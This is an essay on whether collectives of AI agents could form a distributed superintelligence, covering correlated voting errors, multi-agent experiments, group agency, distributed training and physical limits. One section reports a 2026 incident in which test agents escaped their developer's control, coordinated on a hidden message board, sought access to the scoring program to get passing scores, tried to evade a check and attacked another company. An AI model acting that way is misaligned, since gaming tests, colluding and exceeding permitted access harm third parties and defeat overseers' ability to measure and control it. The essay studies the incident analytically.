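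However, Genewein and colleagues note that an AI cannot always learn how to act from a record of what others did. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients may die more often than others, and an AI that sees only the records could conclude that the drug is dangerous. Copying also tends to remove the differences between members that helped the ulcer researchers.

### What a million copies are worth

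We can put a number on that loss by looking at votes. Suppose 101 agents answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them will be right, and a majority needs only 51. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, even though each agent is not much better than a coin. (If each agent were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, so voting can also make a bad group worse.)

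Copies of one model will not have independent errors, since they learned from the same data and will tend to misunderstand the same things. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. If v is the variance of a single vote, the average of n votes has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent voters the group is worth:

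m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | What 101 agents are worth | What a million agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a million agents are equivalent to about five independent voters, only a fifth of a voter more than 101 agents. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent voters is right about 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding agents. A group of 101 agents with a correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to more than three times as many independent voters as a million agents with a correlation of 0.2.

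The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will vary with the kind of question. The calculation also applies only where the group must choose an answer by counting opinions. If someone can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests, one success is enough. If each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a proof, a million independent attempts would produce ten successes on average, and the chance that they all fail would be about 1 in 22,000. I therefore expect large collectives of copies to do best in fields where answers are hard to find and easy to check, although a shared blind spot could still make every copy fail.

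### Work that has to happen in order

However independent its members are, a collective also has to wait for steps that depend on earlier steps, like the ten sequential days in the 100-day project described earlier. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and n workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, if a job would take one agent 1,000 hours and 5% of the work (50 hours) must be done in sequence, 20 agents would need 97.5 hours. A thousand would need just under 51 hours, and a million would need 50 hours and about three seconds. Adding agents can never bring the time below 50 hours, so they can never finish the job more than 20 times faster than one agent could.

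Faster members finish the sequential steps sooner, but only where those steps consist of thinking. Faster thinking does not speed up a cell culture that needs two days to grow.

This limit affects how a collective could qualify as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues want a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Suppose two of those ten years are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. A collective whose members think at human speed could not finish in one year, however large it was. If its members thought four times as fast, they would complete those steps in six months, provided they did not have to wait for experiments.

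### Experiments on groups

Psychologists have studied whether groups have a general ability like the one measured in individuals. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) traces the individual version to Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported evidence for a similar factor in human groups, and Evans and colleagues cite that work to support their view that intelligence depends on interaction. A group factor alone doesn't establish that view, because a group of clever people would probably do well on many tasks even if they worked together badly. A fair test would hold the members' ability constant and change only how they work together.

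This is easier with AI, since an experimenter can use the same model alone and in a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did so with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- agents that work separately and have their results combined at the end
- agents that report to a coordinator
- agents that debate with one another
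- agents that have a coordinator and can also talk among themselves

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total number of working steps, so a team could not score higher simply by doing more work. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. The table shows the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
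| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent had to search news and company filings one at a time and ran out of steps before it could go into much depth. A team of agents with a coordinator could examine several sources at once, and the average score rose from 35% to 63%.

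In Minecraft, the single agent could build a diorite wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent was assigned to research the recipe, which took only a moment to find, and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did useful work. The single agent averaged 57% on the Minecraft tasks, compared with 17% for agents working separately.

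Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the results for finance and Minecraft, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the single agent's lowest score was 32%, on the web task, and the best team there improved on it only slightly. Their statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

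They report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinating agent that checked the work reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. When they counted failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, though checking the work still helped.

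These results may not apply to a planetary collective, for two reasons. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may coordinate better or have less need to. More importantly, the teams had to divide a fixed budget, whereas a growing collective would add computing power with each new member. The experiment shows when splitting up a given amount of work helps, but it provides less evidence about what happens when there is far more computing power than one agent could use.

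*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to that question by increasing the number of agents that run on the same model. With small models of seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), performance only fell as the team grew. Models about ten times larger did benefit from some additional agents, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks dropped sharply once the team passed its best size. Accuracy was less sensitive to team size on tasks that mainly required knowledge. This is a poor sign for a collective of identical copies, at least if they all discuss the same exam question, but copies that each work on a different problem would not have this difficulty.

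Specialisation may also be possible without separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced teams with one agent that chose from a library of skills. The single agent performed nearly as well as the teams while processing much less text and responding faster. Its choices became unreliable once the library grew past a certain size, mainly because some skills were too similar to tell apart. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy, so that the agent could choose a category before a skill, reduced the problem, so even a single agent seems to need this kind of structure once it has enough skills.

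## When a distributed system counts as one entity

Kim and colleagues knew how many agents were in each team because they had set the teams up themselves. The parts of a planetary system won't be so clearly labeled. If thousands of programs in dozens of countries pass work to one another, an observer has to decide whether they form one intelligence, several, or just a lot of programs. People use at least six tests to decide this, often without saying which, and the tests can give conflicting results.

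### Six tests of unity

Shared goals are neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to count as one entity, though they can make it seem more like one. A crew that all want to get their ship home seem more like a unit than a crowd in which everyone wants something different. But thousands of people who have never heard of one another want a cure for malaria, and that doesn't make them one entity. A smoker who wants both a cigarette and to quit is still one person, despite having conflicting goals.

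A second test is shared memory, which means that all the parts can use and add to the same store of information. This seems important because a person can recall what they learned yesterday without sending themselves a message, but it doesn't settle whether a system is one entity. Two rival firms can contribute to the same public database and remain rivals, and an intelligence agency can keep most of its files from most of its staff and still be one agency.

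Tight integration alone does not determine whether a system's parts count as one entity. Parts are tightly integrated if they affect one another quickly and strongly, and much more than they affect anything outside the system. Good had something like this in mind when he wrote that two machines in close enough communication might count as one. But trading programs at two banks can respond to each other within milliseconds even though each is designed to profit at the other's expense. And a submarine crew that has been out of radio contact for weeks still acts for its navy if it follows the orders it had when it left port.

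Central control, where one part directs the others, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to count as one entity, though it would explain how the system acts in a single direction. An air traffic controller directs aircraft from many airlines without turning them into one airline, and a brain is one entity even though no single neuron directs the rest.

Common fate means that the parts of a system survive or perish together. The cells of a body mostly do, so they have little to gain from competing. But passengers on an aeroplane also share a fate for a few hours without becoming one entity, and a lizard can survive losing its tail, even though the tail was part of it.

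The last test is whether the system can act consistently as a whole. It has to reach judgements, act in line with them, and revise one when two conflict. A company that signs a contract in March and delivers the goods in June passes, even if half its staff have left in between. Regular behaviour alone is not enough. A country's drivers all keep to the same side of the road, but they cannot make commitments as a single body. The system does not have to be perfectly consistent, because a person can hold contradictory beliefs for years and still count as one entity.

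This last test matters most for claims about a planetary intelligence. The other five describe how the parts are related, and each can help a system settle on an answer and act on it, but none guarantees that it will. Consistency also comes in degrees, so a system might be one agent on some subjects and many on others. Rovane (2014) argues that rational unity is always a product of effort and will, and that it can arise in a group, in part of a person or across a whole human life. If so, an agent's boundaries need not match those of a data centre or a human body.

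### Three judges and a retrial

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed an influential account of group agents, which are collectives that themselves form beliefs and goals and act on them. Courts, companies and political parties are typical examples. A group's beliefs cannot always be whatever most of its members believe, because of a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

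Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if either the first trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
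| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but most of the judges reject each ground for a retrial, and most still want a retrial. If the court votes only on the outcome, it will order a retrial without a reason that most of its members accept. If it votes on the two grounds and applies the law to the results, it will refuse a retrial that two of its three judges favour. It could also order the retrial and declare that one of the grounds applies, although two judges think it doesn't. Any consistent set of judgements must go against the majority on at least one question.

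The problem also arises when the questions come up months apart. Suppose the court rules in January that the evidence was admissible and in February that nobody forced the confession. If it follows those rulings, it will refuse a retrial in March. Someone could predict that refusal by reading the two earlier rulings, but would get it wrong by asking the judges only about the retrial. In this sense the court has a view of its own, even though it consists only of judges and their procedures.

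The dilemma arises only when members disagree. A million copies of one model with the same information would probably all give the same answers, so the group's judgement would match each copy's. Copies that had seen different evidence could face the same dilemma as the judges.

### Are group agents only useful descriptions?

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is real or a fiction. The sceptical view has some force because judges do everything that a court does. Saying that a court believes something may therefore be shorthand for a longer description of the judges.

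One reply is that neurons do everything a brain does, yet we don't conclude that people are fictions. List and Pettit accept an account of agency called interpretationism, on which something is an agent if we can explain and predict its behaviour better by treating it as one. On this account, describing a court as an agent can be both useful and literally true.

Critics can accept this standard and still argue that groups fail it. Suppose the court votes on the two grounds separately, and Judge A wants a retrial badly enough to lie. Judge A votes that the confession was forced, so that ground passes two to one and the court orders a retrial. The court's official position is now that the confession was forced, though only Judge B believes it. We can explain the ruling only by looking at Judge A's tactics, which we miss if we treat the court as a single agent.

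This is a good objection to explaining how a group reached its judgement purely at the level of the group, but it is less damaging to predictions about what happens next. The court will have to treat the confession as forced in later hearings, regardless of which judges believed that it was, so lawyers can predict those hearings better by reading the ruling than by interviewing the judges. Tactical voting is also most likely when members have different goals, so it should be a bigger problem for a collective of rival companies' AI systems than for copies of one model working on the same task.

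### Five systems compared

The table gives rough answers for five systems.

| System | Shared goals | Shared memory | Tight integration | Central control | Common fate | Acts as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | On a few matters |
| World economy | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Multinational company | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
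| A million copies of one model that share updates | Partly | Partly | Only at updates | From outside | Partly | Not by default |
| Rival AI systems that trade | No | Little | Partly | No | No | No |

An ant colony can act as a unit even though no ant is in charge. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders. When a colony moves, different ants may explore different sites, but the colony usually ends up in one nest. Its main weakness as a candidate for intelligence is that it can decide very few questions this way.

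The world economy is a harder case. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (Morris, 2025) lists it with octopuses and humans as a system with sensing, memory, autonomy and goal-setting. Sensing seems reasonable, because prices respond quickly to news of a failed harvest. Goal-setting is much more doubtful, because the same economy produces cigarettes and treatments for lung cancer, and nothing in it has to choose between them. Traders remove some inconsistencies, such as a difference in the price of wheat between two nearby ports, but they do so for their own profit. It is hard to say what would count as a mistake by the economy as a whole, whereas a court that rejected both grounds for a retrial and then ordered one would have a mistake to correct.

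A multinational company passes the last test mainly because it has procedures for doing so, such as board votes and legal checks of new contracts against old ones. It can have goals even if many of its employees care little about them. Its edges are vague, however, because it may depend on contractors and franchised shops that other people own.

Similarity does little to make the million copies one entity. Suppose one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. They have the same abilities and learn from the same updates, but one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. Even if an update taught each of them what the other had learned, they could be opponents again the next day. If their developer gave them a common task and a way to reconcile their conclusions, they would be much closer to a single agent.

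Rival AI systems that trade are the weakest candidate, because an exchange requires only that both sides expect to gain. But two of them could set up a joint venture by contract, with its own budget and rules, and the venture might count as a group agent even though its owners together did not.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A July 2026 incident provides evidence about a real collective of copies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that agents OpenAI was testing had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the 1,200 or so agents on the unsanctioned message board mentioned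 earlier had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of these were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had similar goals, but that is different from having one goal between them. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and each was looking for a way to get a passing score. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it. Only 25 had an assignment or an agreed share of the work as a reason, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. (An agent could have several reasons.)

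Even so, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of them believed they had already lost their own chance of passing. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents also pressed them to volunteer, so these experiments are weaker evidence of a shared purpose than they might seem. The investigators noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades, in which one agent did another a favour in return for the same one.

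The message board worked as a shared memory that outlasted the agents that wrote on it. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more of its budget left. Agents also used the board to learn something about how the test scored finished work. A single agent could hardly have discovered this, because its run ended when it submitted its work. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

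No agent controlled the whole group. The newcomer became an important coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, apparently because of something outside their control. They included the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, though some of the remaining agents carried on.

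The evidence about consistency is mixed. The agents developed rules about who owned a shared file and who could veto a change to it. When a file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. In a dispute over ethics, one agent asked permission to email the owner of some data, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. Yet most of the agents went on to join the attack, although many of them recognised that it was outside their task. One refused because it considered the activity malicious.

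The agents also had trouble telling one another apart. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, and at least 19 published keys for checking them. The parts of a single mind would not normally need to prove their identity to one another. The group also shared at least one serious mistake. The agents spent days trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never implemented that check. They believed in it because they had read the same paper, so their errors were far from independent.

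This looks more like a hastily formed organisation than a single mind. Some of the small teams, such as the one that restored the file, were better candidates for group agency than all 1,200 agents together. Even that conclusion should be treated with some caution, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. They also had no time to check the analysis of motives carefully.

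### Singletons and distributed minds

Even if the agents had become a single mind, they would still have been far from ruling the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A distributed mind is defined by how it is built, so it need not have this authority.

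A singleton does not have to be a distributed mind. A human world dictator could be one, and so could a superintelligent machine in a single building if it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A democratic world republic could also qualify, even if its citizens pursued conflicting goals as they do in democracies today, provided that its decisions were final.

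An AI system could run across data centres on three continents, with every part working on the same plan, while its owner still paid taxes and competed with other companies. That system would be a distributed mind but not a singleton. If two planet-wide minds shared the Earth and competed for electricity, neither would be a singleton unless it could overrule the other.

Bostrom defines an agency very broadly, and suggests that if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same basic values, they and their values would together form a singleton. This seems too broad, because people with the same values can still fail to coordinate. For example, two equally kind drivers may each wave the other through a junction, so that neither moves. The EA Forum's entry on singletons more usefully requires humanity as a whole to behave roughly like a coherent agent. Shared values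 would make that easier, but people would still need some way to settle who does what.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international institutions. Even if he is right, these people and institutions would not necessarily merge into one mind. The trend is towards larger political units, whose members have continued to think separately.

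### Why a score needs a boundary

A measurement of intelligence must specify which entity is being measured. Suppose that a person and one copy of an AI model each answer ten questions an hour equally well, and that a million copies are running. One copy matches the person, while all the copies together answer a million times as many questions. Both figures are correct, and the result depends on whether the entity is one copy or all of them, even though each copy's ability stays the same.

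The human side of a comparison also needs a boundary. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large human organisations, but a drug company draws on university research, outside laboratories and other firms' software. If the AI system can search the internet during a test but the company can't use its suppliers, the test will exaggerate the difference between them.

Testers cannot always find one correct boundary, because agents can exist inside other agents, as a department does inside a company. They can still state which parts, tools and people they include, and keep these the same throughout the test. They can also remove or isolate some parts and repeat the test. If performance hardly changes, those parts probably contributed little to that task.

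In the July incident, the boundary between agents failed during a test. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and intended to keep the agents separate, so each score was meant to measure one agent. Once hundreds of them were pooling their work, a passing score could have reflected work by agents that had already stopped running.

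## How distance and energy limit a planet-sized mind

The parts of a distributed system have to exchange signals to be one entity, and no signal travels faster than light. Two places on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 km apart along the surface. Light covers that distance in 67 milliseconds in a vacuum and in about 100 milliseconds in optical fibre, because glass slows it by about a third. Real cables take detours, so actual delays are longer.

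A message through fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, a delay that hardly matters to a person but matters more the faster a mind runs. For a mind a million times faster than a human, 100 milliseconds lasts about 28 hours, so it would wait more than two days for an answer. At a trillion times human speed, a subjective year lasts about 32 microseconds, in which light covers about 9.5 km, and the same message would take more than 3,000 subjective years to arrive.

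### Why a fast mind has to be small

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time the system's parts need for one step of work:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

If S is about 1 or less, the parts spend little time waiting for one another. A human brain is about 10 cm long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per step. Its S is therefore about 1. Sandberg gives the internet an S of about 3, but he uses a length of only 1,000 km and apparently a step of one millisecond. For two computers on opposite sides of the Earth that each take a step every nanosecond, S is about 100 million.

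A human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act. Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could stretch across 30,000 km, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delays began to slow it down. Light in fibre travels only about 20,000 km in that time, so such a mind could be at most about the size of the Earth. This estimate is generous, because some signals in a real brain arrive within a few milliseconds. A faster mind would have to be proportionally smaller.

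| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time for a message to the far side of the Earth (fibre) | Largest size by Sandberg's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 30 km |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 30 metres |
| 1 billion | 3.2 years | 3 cm |
| 1 trillion | 3,200 years | 0.03 mm |

It is unclear how far down this table a mind could go. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. So even if imitating one firing took 1,000 transistor steps in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This seems a reasonable estimate of what the hardware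 allows, but it assumes the right software exists.

A trillionfold speedup is much harder to reach. A mind at that speed would have to simulate up to 10^14 successive firings of a single neuron every second. Sandberg puts the limit for computers made of ordinary molecules at about 10^15 steps per second, because faster switching takes enough energy to break the molecules' bonds. At that limit, the computer would have about ten steps for each firing. A system a trillion times more capable than a human would therefore probably get most of its advantage from something other than speed.

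### Fast parts and a slow whole

A planet-sized system can still contain very fast parts if they rarely need to communicate with one another. Sandberg points out that the brain works somewhat like this. Its low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower high-level systems intervene when needed. He suggests that a much larger mind could have more levels, each slower than the one below.

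Suppose a planetary system consists of data halls 30 metres long, each thinking a million times faster than a human. A message to another hall 30 km away would take two and a half subjective minutes. One to a hall 3,000 km away would take about four hours, and one to the far side of the Earth would take the 28 hours mentioned above. The halls would have to settle most questions on their own and consult other continents only about matters that could wait a few subjective days. Before the telegraph, trading companies gave their overseas agents a great deal of freedom for the same reason.

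However fast the halls were, the whole system would need at least about a tenth of a second to make a decision using information from every continent. That is about half the time a person takes to react to a light. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a planet-sized system with all its parts in step could run at about 25 cycles a second. He adds that the outside world might move at a convenient speed for a civilisation of fast minds as a whole, even though it would seem frozen to each member.

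Longer connections also take up more space because they need more material. Sandberg illustrates this with Zeus, an imaginary computer made of a diamond ball with a radius of 9,000 km and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Only one in a hundred of its connections is long, yet the connections take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. The processors form a layer about 1,350 metres thick, and almost everything beneath them is wiring.

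### Training one model in many places

AI developers face a mild version of this problem when they train a model. In conventional training, copies of the model average what they have learned after every step. Inside a data centre, messages take a few microseconds and connections carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that a round trip on the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and an ordinary connection carries about a thousandth as much data. One exchange over a home connection could take tens of minutes, while the step itself takes less than a second.

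The main remedy is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the change in its parameters. A coordinating program combines these changes into one update for every site. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared this method with conventional training on two machines. Total traffic was 94 gigabytes when the machines exchanged updates every 128 steps, compared with 200,000 gigabytes for conventional training. The model's predictions were slightly worse, though with four machines they were slightly better. Less frequent exchange accounts for only a 128-fold reduction, so the conventional method must also have sent more data per exchange.

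*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that removes the need for sites to wait for one another. The method divides the model into 24 fragments, and each site sends one fragment per step while it continues to train. The coordinating program can update the model even if only one site has reported, and it gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Models of up to nine billion parameters trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

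Decoupling the sites also helps with breakdowns, which a planetary system would have constantly. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, one fails about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of this case, conventional training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips, while training across eight decoupled sites spent 88%.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The connections between regions carried two to five gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, sending a full copy of the model at those rates would take about 38 to 96 seconds, whereas a signal crosses the country in a few hundredths of a second. The amount of data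 is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the speed of light at present. Adding cables would let companies send more data at once but would not shorten the signal's travel time, so delay would become the harder problem if AI systems became much faster.

The Agora experiment went further by letting strangers take part. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no contributor had the whole model. The network was 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster.

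Both models are small by current standards. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), Agora did about 9×10^15 FLOP/s of useful training work. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a single Nvidia cluster that reached 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s, nearly 1,500 times as much, while training a model with two trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes open networks like Agora from very large data centres that one company links together, and the linked data centres have far more computing power.

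So far, the largest developers have mostly kept their chips close together. According to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026), Meta's Prometheus system has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings in New Albany, Ohio, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. The main reason to spread chips out is electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a ten-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are already developing networks to join distant sites.

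Running a trained model is easier to distribute than training one, because copies that answer different questions need not communicate. Even phones can take part. Comben's *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* reports one company's claim that about 40,000 phones are active on its network each day and that their tasks include running AI models. But phones have too little memory to hold a large model, and dividing one among distant machines would make it slow. If a model were split into seven stages on different continents, with a delay of 100 milliseconds between each stage and the next, every token would take at least 0.7 seconds. A 500-word answer would take more than seven minutes, though the system could work on many other answers at the same time.

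These results support the idea of a planetary system whose parts work separately and share what they learn. They provide much less support for the idea of a single train of thought spanning every continent.

### The power for a trillion brains

A planetary system also needs energy, and the amount depends on how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating this. One method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up.

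Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives a narrower range of 10^15 to 10^16, but Carlsmith's wider one better reflects how little neuroscientists agree on. Carlsmith also warns that a computer would need enough memory and fast enough internal connections to use its FLOP/s.

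A trillion human brains, about 125 times the number of people alive, would provide 10^27 FLOP/s of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A computer with that capacity would not necessarily be a trillion times as intelligent as one brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a trillion would use 2×10^13 watts. Humanity's total energy use, including fuel for heating and transport, is about 600 exajoules a year, or 1.9×10^13 watts. Even if the computer were as efficient as the brain, running it would therefore roughly double humanity's energy use.

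Today's chips are less efficient than the brain if Carlsmith's middle estimate is right. Each GB300 chip in the Nvidia cluster sustained 1.06×10^15 FLOP/s, or about one brain's worth. We can estimate the power each chip needs from Colossus 2, a very large data centre. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that it has 550,000 chips, most of them GB300s. If we assume that Colossus 2 draws about 950 megawatts, close to the one gigawatt that Exame gives for Prometheus, each chip would need about 1,700 watts, including a share of the cooling and other equipment.

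A trillion brains' worth of these chips would need about 1.6×10^15 watts, more than 80 times humanity's present energy use. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, and the Earth intercepts 1.7×10^17 watts in total, so the chips would need nearly 1% of that. The ground receives much less per square metre, about 180 watts averaged over day and night and all weather. To power the chips, panels that converted a fifth of this into electricity would have to cover about 45 million square kilometres, nearly a third of the world's land.

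Carlsmith's range makes an enormous difference to the answer:

| FLOP/s per brain | Power for a trillion brains' worth of today's chips | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6×10^13 watts | A little less than humanity's energy use |
| 10^15 | 1.6×10^15 watts | Nearly 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^17 | 1.6×10^17 watts | Nearly all the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^21 | 1.6×10^21 watts | More than 9,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth |

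### Getting rid of the heat

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the 1.6×10^15 watts came from nuclear power rather than sunlight, the chips would release about three watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about four watts per square metre. Such a computer could therefore warm the climate substantially without burning any fossil fuel.

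A fast mind has to be small, which also makes it harder to cool. A trillion brains packed together at their natural density would form a ball about 1.4 km across. Light crosses that distance in under five microseconds, so by Sandberg's reasoning the ball could think as a unit at about 20,000 times human speed. But even at human speed, its surface would have to reach about 2,800 kelvin to radiate away the heat, roughly the temperature of an incandescent bulb's filament, and the inside would be hotter still.

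In a later post, Sandberg finds that a ball with the power density of a brain could have a radius of at most two kilometres before its surface reached 3,600 kelvin, the temperature at which he expects molecular matter to melt. Coolant and large radiators would help, but pipes take up room and push the processors further apart. Spreading the machines over a planet makes them much easier to cool, but signals take longer to travel between them.

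### How far efficiency could improve

Most of these difficulties would disappear if chips became efficient enough, and physics leaves a great deal of room for that. The best-known limit, which takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer, concerns erasing information. When a computer sets a bit to zero regardless of its previous value, it must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

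Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9×10^-21 joules. A GB300 chip running at 1,700 watts uses about 1.6×10^-12 joules per FLOP, enough to erase more than 500 million bits at that minimum.

Landauer's limit does not determine how many bits a FLOP has to erase. If each FLOP had to erase 1,000 bits, a trillion brains' worth of computing would need at least 2.9 gigawatts, about three times the power we assumed for Colossus 2. Any system that engineers know how to build would need far more power, but Landauer's limit alone does not rule out that much computing on Earth.

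Carlsmith also uses the limit to estimate the most computation a brain could do. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP's worth of work in the brain erased at least a few bits, the brain could do no more than roughly 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since the brain might do some of its work without erasing bits.

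Computers might be able to do the same. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases nothing and Landauer's limit does not apply to those steps. Sandberg explains that such a computer would still have to erase bits to correct errors and deal with an outside world that doesn't run backwards. He expects this overhead to be modest, but nobody has built a reversible computer on anything like the necessary scale.

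The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in a colder computer. At three kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of its value at room temperature. On Earth this doesn't help much, because a refrigerator needs at least as much energy to pump out the heat as the lower temperature saves.

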